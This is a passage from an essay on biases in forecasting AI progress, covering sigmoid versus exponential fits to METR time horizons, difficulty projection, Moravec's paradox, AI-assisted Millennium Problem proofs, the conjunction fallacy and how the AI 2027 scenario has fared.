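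People who expect very fast progress have made this error too. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes how the project's staff, some of whom wrote the scenario AI 2027, did in the AI Digest survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. But relative to other participants, Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. In each case they had predicted more progress than there was.

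Unlike a test score, a time horizon has no fixed ceiling, but its growth might still level off. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit this possibility about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and later flattens. It is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling. METR had thought any inflection was far in the future. Using METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Ge and colleagues dated the inflection to 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

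It is very hard to see a ceiling coming. When a sigmoid has reached a share s of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its early growth is higher by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

When a logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, an exponential with the same early growth is only 11% higher, a gap easily hidden by the differences between individual models. When the logistic curve reaches 50%, the exponential is twice as high. By the time the gap is obvious, much of the slowdown has already happened.

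Ge and colleagues' sigmoid has an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But this measure favours the sigmoid, which they fitted by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself. That gives the latest models the most weight, because their horizons are the longest. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so that a 10% error counts equally for an old model and a new one. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and nobody had yet tested either curve on models released later. Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't fair, and say that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

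Later measurements count against this sigmoid. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a 50% horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed inflection. The sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so if it passes near GPT-5's measurement, its ceiling must be below 428 minutes, or about seven hours. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, but this one would have to be more than twice the true value for the sigmoid to fit.

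The paper's second model has fared better so far. It treats ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The first sigmoid passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. One technology speeds up while the other slows down, so the product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version with any number of evenly spaced technologies, that ability can grow at most fourfold once the last one has passed its inflection point, unless somebody invents something new.

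This model's predictions stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off, so the high readings of spring 2026 are consistent with it. Todd's judgement in October that AI was still on the faster trend is weak evidence against it, since a plateau that began in the summer might not have been visible by then. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath can't show whether ability has levelled off, because a score of 94% has to flatten even if the underlying ability keeps growing. METR would need longer tasks to see whether horizons are still growing. Even if they are, Ge and colleagues could still be right about how progress works, because their model allows for another breakthrough as large as reasoning, though they leave others to judge how likely that is.

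## Judging machines by what people find hard

Forecasters can use a growth rate to estimate how fast AI will improve, but not which abilities will come first. To guess the order, most people draw on their own experience of learning, in which arithmetic comes before calculus and calculus long before original research. Difficulty projection means assuming that the tasks people find easy or hard will be easy or hard for a machine too. It is a case of attribute substitution, because the forecaster judges how hard a task would be for a person instead of how hard it is for an AI system. This can lead forecasters to underestimate how soon a machine will do something that only gifted people can do, and to overestimate the machine's general ability once it has done it.

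Difficulty projection is narrower than anthropomorphism, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues define in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) as attributing human-like properties, including emotions, intentions and social capacities, to non-human things. They separate judgements about what a thing can do, such as plan or communicate, from judgements about what it can feel, such as pain or hunger. A person can project difficulty onto a machine without attributing feelings or intentions to it. An engineer who thinks of a language model as just arithmetic may still assume that a system that proves theorems can count the letters in a word. Conversely, someone who confides in a chatbot may know that it can't do their tax return.

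### Why the inference works for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and researchers have found the same pattern in mental tests ever since. People also learn many skills in a fixed order. A person's answer to one well-chosen question can therefore indicate a lot about their other abilities.

Suppose 100 people apply for an accounting job. Fifty can reconcile a bank statement. Ten can do the much harder task of combining the accounts of a group of companies, and all ten can also reconcile a bank statement. The employer tests an applicant on one task and wants to know whether they can do the other.

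| Test result | Chance of being able to do the other task, before the test | After the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on the hard task | 50% | 100% |
| Failure on the hard task | 50% | 44% |
| Success on the easy task | 10% | 20% |
| Failure on the easy task | 10% | 0% |

A person who succeeds at the hard task can also do the easy one, and a person who fails the easy task can't do the hard one. Failing the hard task or passing the easy one is much weaker evidence about the other task. An employer who tests an AI system in the same way will probably draw the same conclusions. But the system did not learn accounting in the order that people do. Its training data may have included thousands of worked examples of group accounts, yet it may have trouble reading a scanned bank statement. If the two abilities were unrelated in AI systems, the employer could learn nothing about one task from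 the result on the other.

AI models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, because newer and larger models are usually better at almost everything. A high score on one test is therefore evidence that a model will beat its predecessors on others, but it is much weaker evidence about which tasks the model will fail.

### What people conclude from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how people generalise from one answer by a language model to another. They recruited participants online and gave each 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects such as law, chemistry and logic. Most random pairs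 changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would, and used mostly those. They collected 18,972 examples.

People's revisions were fairly predictable. The trained model could distinguish a pair that had changed people's estimates from one that had not 81% of the time. It predicted that people are more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, seeing a model answer a basic question about colour correctly would hardly affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but seeing it get the colour question wrong probably would. As the table shows, this reasoning is sensible when judging job applicants.

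Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the answers of eight real models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. For each question they calculated

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the probability that people gave to a right answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, which suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and Alpaca worst, at 0.466. With α = 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca.

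Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly. But the evidence for a difference between large and small models is weak. When α is 99, the score almost equals people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. That doubt was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The numbers better support the simpler conclusion that people would have given either model about a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it got wrong. Even this conclusion depends on the trained model's estimates of people's expectations, because the participants did not judge named models.

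The paper also shows how a more capable model can do worse in practice. One model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who wrongly concludes that the second model can do all mathematics may give it equal numbers of all three types of problem, and it will get a third of them wrong. She trusts the first model only with arithmetic, so it gets every problem she gives it right.

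The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested difficulty projection more directly in 2024. They expected people to conclude too much from an AI system's failures on tasks that people find easy and its successes on tasks that people find hard, results that would be decisive in judging a human applicant. Their laboratory experiments supported this. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice, users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer if it was very different from the one they expected, even though answers closer to their expectations were just as uninformative.

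Projection affects what people think a model will choose as well as what they think it can do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked subjects to make decisions involving risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and games of strategy. The subjects then predicted what GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they were close. In every problem, their average prediction was much nearer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual subjects' predictions also leaned towards their own choices.

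He and colleagues describe a subject's prediction as

ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

A person with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose that the average person would put $60 of $100 into a risky investment, GPT-4o would put in $90, and a cautious subject would put in $40. If her ρ is 0.5 and her r is 0.2 (both invented), her prediction for GPT-4o will be $20 (half of her own amount) + $30 (half of the average person's) + $6 (a fifth of the $30 gap between GPT-4o and the average person) = $56, which is $34 too low.

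Past experience with generative AI did not make people's predictions more accurate. In a repeat of the experiment, subjects predicted other people's choices instead of GPT-4o's. They projected their own choices about as strongly as before, but the projection did less harm, and their predictions were much more accurate.

Vafa and colleagues and He and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the errors they found may differ in size for the systems of 2026. He and colleagues say that newer models may come closer to what people expect on average. They think self-projection will be more persistent, because people with different preferences can't all be right to expect a model to choose as they would. Neither group asked participants for forecasts, so finding out whether projection distorts forecasts requires comparing what people predicted with what happened.

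### From a hard feat to general intelligence

Chess is the classic example of inferring too much from a feat that people find hard. In the 1950s the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon thought that a successful chess machine would get close to the core of human intellect. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter similarly guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess.

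The belief that chess requires general intelligence can lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI progress. Someone who sees a program play well may conclude that general intelligence is near, while someone who thinks general intelligence is far off will conclude that machines won't beat the best players for a long time.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, described a related mistake, which Hubert Dreyfus later made famous as the first-step fallacy. When a machine begins to do something badly that it previously couldn't do at all, observers assume that the same kind of work will lead to it doing the task well. Dreyfus liked to repeat his brother's comparison with claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Unlike the chess error, which generalizes from one task to all the others, this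 fallacy concerns progress within a single task. Difficulty projection may contribute to both, because a person who can translate clumsily will usually become fluent with practice.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel thought no program would ever reliably translate the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know how big boxes and pens are to tell that this pen is a child's playpen and not a writing instrument. He was right that the methods of his day would not produce good translations, but language models now handle such sentences easily, using methods he did not foresee. The first-step fallacy is a good reason not to treat early success as proof of what will follow, but it doesn't help a forecaster tell which early successes will lead to further progress.

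Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave a similar warning about AlphaGeometry, a system that solves difficult geometry problems. Google DeepMind had called it a milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence. They replied that logical inference programs had been proving geometry theorems since the 1950s and that AlphaGeometry was still far from general intelligence. This is a fair judgement of AlphaGeometry, which did only geometry, but a reader who concluded that AI was far from mastering mathematics would have been badly wrong within two years.

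### Forecasts of a famous proof

Research mathematics is a good test of the opposite error, the assumption that AI will master last what people find hardest. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. People had solved only one of them by the summer of 2026. The table shows what various groups expected of AI. The last forecast, from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), had only 17 participants.

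| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium one | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help | 60% by 2040 |
| Benjamin Todd | AI solves such a problem | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI solves a Millennium problem independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

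Todd reports the first and third forecasts, and the second comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Todd also recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such rapid progress, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, such as a point where the speed becomes infinite. According to OpenAI, its system proved that a fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth force acts on it, which establishes one of the alternative statements in the official description of the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's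 mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof that a Navier–Stokes singularity can form without any outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. The same day, Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

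### How far the proofs have been checked

All three proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about.

Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that Lean confirmed OpenAI's proof. The accompanying paper is 166 pages long. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study, published online on 6 October, in which a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University showed that the Lean code does not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The problem is therefore probably solved, but Lean did not check the argument in the paper.

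The evidence for the Riemann proof is stronger, although the proof has no conventional paper, only 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the exact statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. It could be wrong only if all of these checkers missed the same error.

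The November proof about Navier–Stokes has had less scrutiny. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported shortly after the announcement that nobody outside the team had checked it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the general strategy is clear but the authors still need to produce a properly written proof. OpenAI also says its model has solved part of a third Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. The company has kept that 1,147-page proof private, so the claim should not yet count for or against anyone's forecast.

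Official recognition will take longer. The Hong Kong site unwire.hk reports in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) that the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute has not decided whether Alpöge will get the prize. A forecast could therefore still turn out to be right if it requires official recognition or a proof that AI found independently.

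### Was difficulty projection to blame?

The AI researchers' median date was about 28 years too late, but one result that came earlier than forecast doesn't show a bias. If the chance was the same each year and added up to 50% by 2054, there was about a 4% chance of the result by September 2026. LEAP's experts gave it a 10% chance by 2027. The November proofs add little evidence of bias because they share a cause with the first result.

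The order of the dates is more revealing. In the same December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. As in 2023, they expected AI to produce a famous mathematical proof only after that, this time twelve years later. Underestimating the speed of AI progress would explain why their dates were too late, but not why they put mathematics last. AI has already produced the proof, but it still fails at many everyday tasks.

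Difficulty projection would explain this order. A problem that has defeated the best mathematicians for generations seems like the last thing a machine could do. But some respondents may not have counted a Millennium problem as a task for human workers. Naming a hard task may also have brought its difficulty to mind, as naming occupations may have done. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a second group to rate how hard each task is for people, the same design used in the Tom W. experiment. If machines managed the tasks rated hardest much earlier than forecast, and those rated easiest later than forecast, that would be good evidence of projection.

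Todd's account of his 7% forecast fits projection fairly well. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. That gap is large among people, since many more students do well in exams than prove important theorems. He also says he didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, but that is an error about the speed of progress rather than the order in which AI would gain abilities.

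It is also hard to judge how difficult an unsolved problem is for people. Scientific American reports that experts had considered the Navier–Stokes problem beyond the reach of existing mathematics, but that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out a potential route over the past few years. Science News reports that OpenAI's researchers started on the Millennium problems after hearing rumours about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, yet on the day of the Riemann announcement, a Stanford mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which others are still checking.

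Mathematics also has features that suit machines. A computer can check a formal proof without waiting for an experiment or a customer's opinion, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs millions of times during training. They can also set thousands of agents to work on one problem and keep only the results that pass the check. OpenAI's researchers estimated that running theirs cost millions of dollars. A forecaster who had asked how easy a task is to train for and check, instead of how clever a person must be to do it, would have had reason to expect machines to succeed at mathematics early.

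The Riemann proof could lead people to repeat the chess error. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that people had named the hypothesis in advance as the canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI says he may be right, but that the skill involved may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The comparison with Deep Blue is imperfect, because Claude can also write software and discuss tax law. But the evidence for those abilities comes from testing them directly, and the proof adds little to it.

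### When human time predicts AI success

The best evidence that human difficulty is a useful guide comes from METR, whose time-horizon measure depends on it. Its original study, from March 2025, compared AI models' success rates on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, with the time skilled people needed. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variance in the models' average success across tasks (a correlation of about −0.91). The best models of the time nearly always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but seldom on tasks that took more than about four hours.

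Time is a different kind of difficulty from the need for rare talent. A task usually takes a person longer because it has more steps, and each step is another chance for an AI system to make a mistake from which it does not recover. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which the risk of such a mistake is the same for every minute of human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon h then completes a task of length t with probability

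0.5^(t ÷ h)

A system with a horizon of one hour succeeds on 89% of ten-minute tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Success can fall this way even if the system and people find different steps hard, provided that longer tasks have more steps.

This relationship holds best within one kind of work. In July 2025, METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were tens of times shorter than those for programming. By Ord's formula, a system with a horizon of ten hours in programming and ten minutes on screen tasks would complete a one-hour programming task 93% of the time, but a half-hour screen task only about 13% of the time. Ranking tasks by how long they take people works within each field, but anyone who used it to compare these two tasks would wrongly expect the screen task to be easier for the system. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions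 and automatic scoring, so the high correlation may not hold for work without these.

### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for computers, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless because animals have been evolving them for hundreds of millions of years, even though they take an enormous amount of computation that people don't notice. Abstract thought evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

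Moravec's paradox, that what people do without effort may be hard to build into a machine, is a useful corrective for forecasters. It would have helped with forecasts about chess and perhaps about the Riemann hypothesis. As a general rule, however, it suffers from selection bias, because people remember the surprising cases, where a task is hard for people but easy for machines or the reverse, and ignore the rest.

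| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy for people** | Recognising a cat in a photograph | Tidying an unfamiliar house |
| **Hard for people** | Multiplying ten-digit numbers | Finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease |

Critics can find as many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, as Moravec's supporters can find that are easy for one and hard for the other. Testing the paradox would require a sample of tasks chosen before anyone knew how machines performed on them, and the result would depend on which tasks were included. Tasks also become easier for machines over time. Recognising a cat was hard for them until about 2012, when learning from large collections of labelled photographs began to work well. Someone relying on the evolutionary argument would have expected machine vision to take much longer. Much of the remaining difficulty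 of housework may come from a shortage of training data, because the internet is full of text and pictures but has few records of what hands feel when they pick up a wet glass.

Some of the reasons people find a task hard also apply to machines, and others don't. Preparing a company's accounts takes longer than entering one invoice because it involves more work of the same sort, so a system that often fails at invoices will probably fail at the accounts too. Remembering an obscure tax rule is hard for people because human memory is limited, which is almost no help in predicting how well a machine that can search the whole tax code will do. An accountant who notices that a client sounds worried on the telephone, and asks what has happened to the business, may not think of this as a skill, and a forecaster who judges difficulty by human effort will leave it off the list of things AI still has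 to learn.

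## Why detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are

Once a forecaster has listed what AI still has to learn, she can arrange the items into a story about how they will arrive. She might predict that a tax-software company will release an AI auditor in 2028, that insurers will agree to cover its mistakes a year later, and that AI will do most accountants' work by 2032. Many people would find this story easier to believe than the last prediction alone. But the story can't be more likely, because whenever it comes true, the last prediction does too.

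The conjunction fallacy is rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. It leads people to believe detailed stories too readily, whether about rapid progress or about AI companies going bankrupt. A forecaster who knows about the fallacy can make the opposite mistake by dividing an outcome into many steps and multiplying cautious guesses of each step's probability until the result is close to zero.

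### From Linda to Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman explained the fallacy mainly by representativeness. They asked 88 students how closely Linda, the politically active woman from the earlier experiments, resembled the typical member of various groups. Of these students, 85% ranked her as most like a feminist, less like a feminist bank teller and least like a bank teller. This ranking is sensible for resemblance, but most people also give it when asked about probability.

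A detail can also make a story about the future seem more likely by supplying a cause for something else in it. Students were told that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more likely that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29% made the same mistake when the age was a different man's and so didn't help explain the heart attack.

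Tversky and Kahneman then tested professionals. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them working analysts, estimated the chances of various events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would completely suspend relations. Their geometric mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

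Adding a sharp rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption had a smaller effect, raising the estimated probability from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people who read about the fall in consumption thought of a price rise anyway. If so, a detail makes a story seem most likely when it is plausible but readers would not have thought of it themselves. They also suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded than how likely both events were, and that people anchored on the first, higher figure.

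No single forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, though, and the study doesn't show which group was wrong. If the invasion and the break together had a 0.47% chance, the break alone had at least that chance, and the first group had overlooked an obvious way for it to happen, since Poland was under martial law at the time. Support theory would explain the result this way. So a detailed scenario may correct a reader's oversight, even if the scenario itself is unlikely.

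### Did people misread the question?

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, argued that people who choose the feminist bank teller may be sensibly answering a different question. The mathematical answer doesn't depend on Linda's description, but an experimenter who describes her at length presumably expects the description to matter, so people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". When 18 Munich students were asked to explain the word to an imaginary person with limited German, they gave 39 paraphrases. Only 7 were mathematical, and the most common paraphrase was "possibility".

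Hertwig and Gigerenzer also changed how they posed the question. When students first judged how typical Linda was of each group, which gave her description a purpose, 59% then broke the conjunction rule, instead of 88%. When 20 others estimated how many of 200 such women fitted each description, none broke it. The samples were small, but the effects were large.

Hertwig also objected that "and" can be ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party does not mean only the colleagues who are also friends. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes how he and Kahneman tested this objection together. Different groups estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers", "bank tellers and feminists", or "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig expected the last wording to remove the effect, and Kahneman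 expected it not to. The large replication mentioned earlier, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), used the same three descriptions.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mellers and colleagues, with one other group to estimate | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, with no other groups | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
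| Mellers and colleagues, with five other groups, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, with no other groups | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Only the second experiment came out as Hertwig predicted. The replication used the same conditions as that experiment and found the effect with both wordings, so an ambiguous "and" is probably not the main cause. James, a bohemian, was again the exception. People estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists.

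The forecasters in Istanbul picked from a scale of percentages, so they are less likely than the Munich students to have taken "probability" to mean plausibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that they also can't have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one statement. The study can't rule out that a few forecasters read the combined statement as asking whether either event would happen, which would make a higher figure correct.

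### Chains and alternatives

Suppose that AI can take over accountants' work only if five things happen, and that each has an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.8⁵ = 33%

Each step is a good bet, but the whole chain will probably fail. Now suppose that there are five independent ways to build an AI accountant, each with only a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

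1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Each route is a poor bet, yet together they are more likely to succeed than the chain.

People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had subjects choose between gambles. Most preferred drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to drawing one once from a bag that was half red. They also preferred that single draw to getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). They seem to have anchored on the 90% or the 10%. More experience with the single events may not help much. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013), Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny found that it brought people's estimates for combinations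 more in line with the true values, but the estimates were still too high.

Forecasters make one particular path to advanced AI look too likely when they overestimate the chance that every step in it will happen. They can still underestimate the chance that advanced AI will be developed at all if they underrate the alternative paths. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel may have underrated alternatives in this way when he judged the future of machine translation by the methods he knew.

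Both calculations change if the events share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research goes well. If it does, each step in the chain has a 95% chance and each alternative route a 19% chance. If it doesn't, the figures are 65% and 1%. On average, a step still has an 80% chance and a route 10%, but the whole chain becomes more likely and the chance that at least one route occurs falls, so that the chain is now the more likely of the two.

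| | All five steps happen | At least one route works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 33% | 41% |
| Partly shared causes, as above | 44% | 35% |
| All succeed or fail together | 80% | 10% |

One event can also make another less likely. If exactly one of the five steps is bound to fail, and each is equally likely to be the one, each step still has an 80% chance of success, but the whole chain cannot succeed. If at most one of the five routes can work, their 10% chances add up to a 50% chance that one does. A forecaster who doesn't know how the events are related can say only that the chain has between a 0% and 80% chance of success, and that there is between a 10% and 50% chance that at least one route works.

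### What the writers of AI 2027 claimed

The best-known detailed forecast of AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. It describes month by month how an imaginary company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until it has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In one ending the AI kills humanity, and in the other people slow down and keep control. The writers drew on trends, war games, comments from experts and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. They wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded that version and wrote it again.

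AI 2027's authors said that they aimed at accuracy but were depicting one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees an 85% chance that AGI won't arrive that year, and her median is 2030.

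The sequence of events in AI 2027 is much less likely to be right than the year it forecasts. A story that makes twenty independent claims, each 90% likely, has a 12% chance of being entirely right, and AI 2027 makes far more than twenty. It could be more likely than any other story of that length and still have almost no chance of coming true in full.

Critics of such a scenario argue that its details make it more convincing but less likely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that an analyst can make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes and typical consequences. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be very dangerous, asked his readers how many details their favourite futurist tacks on. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so they chose to be concrete and quantitative. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one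 of the scenario's writers, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is useful even if the hypothesis is unlikely. He and his colleagues wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

This is a good defence of writing the scenario, but it does not address the criticism about its effect on readers. People told that the sketch of Tom W. was unreliable relied on it anyway, and a note about modes and medians may do no better. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi expects very rapid progress but worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. But a reader who thought superintelligence more likely after finishing AI 2027 may have learned something, as the forecasters who read about Poland perhaps did.

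An experiment could separate the effect of a scenario's narrative from the effect of its evidence. One group would read the full story, a second would read only its dates and numbers with the reasons for them, and a third would read nothing. If the first group gave higher probabilities than the second, the narrative would be making the scenario seem more likely than the evidence alone did.

### How the scenario has fared

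According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace by early 2026. At that speed, a year of the scenario's progress would take about eighteen months. In an October 2026 review, Todd cites a later update from the same group, puts the pace at 70 to 90%, and counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts he examined.

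In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If everything ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen in about March 2028, and at 70 to 90%, between May and December 2027. These dates are rough, because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI does more of the research.

A single overall figure also hides errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures. The scenario's estimate of uplift (how much AI speeds up AI researchers' work) was too high from the start. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it made this estimate before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. A team member said on the blog Second Thoughts that uplift scored only 17% mostly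 because the team had changed its mind about how high uplift was at the start, not because uplift had grown slowly since. A forecast that starts too high can therefore score badly on pace even if it predicted the trend correctly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes that the scenario is close to reality, arguing that it greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. In OpenAI's published data on its own work, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. Company data on real work are a useful check on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. But because the two measure different things, the scenario could be nearly right about test results and still be badly wrong about research.

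Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecasts do not match the scenario's dates either. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Even after a quarter in which progress beat their expectations, he put the milestone more than a year later than the similar one in the scenario.

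### Why a good grade does not vindicate the detail

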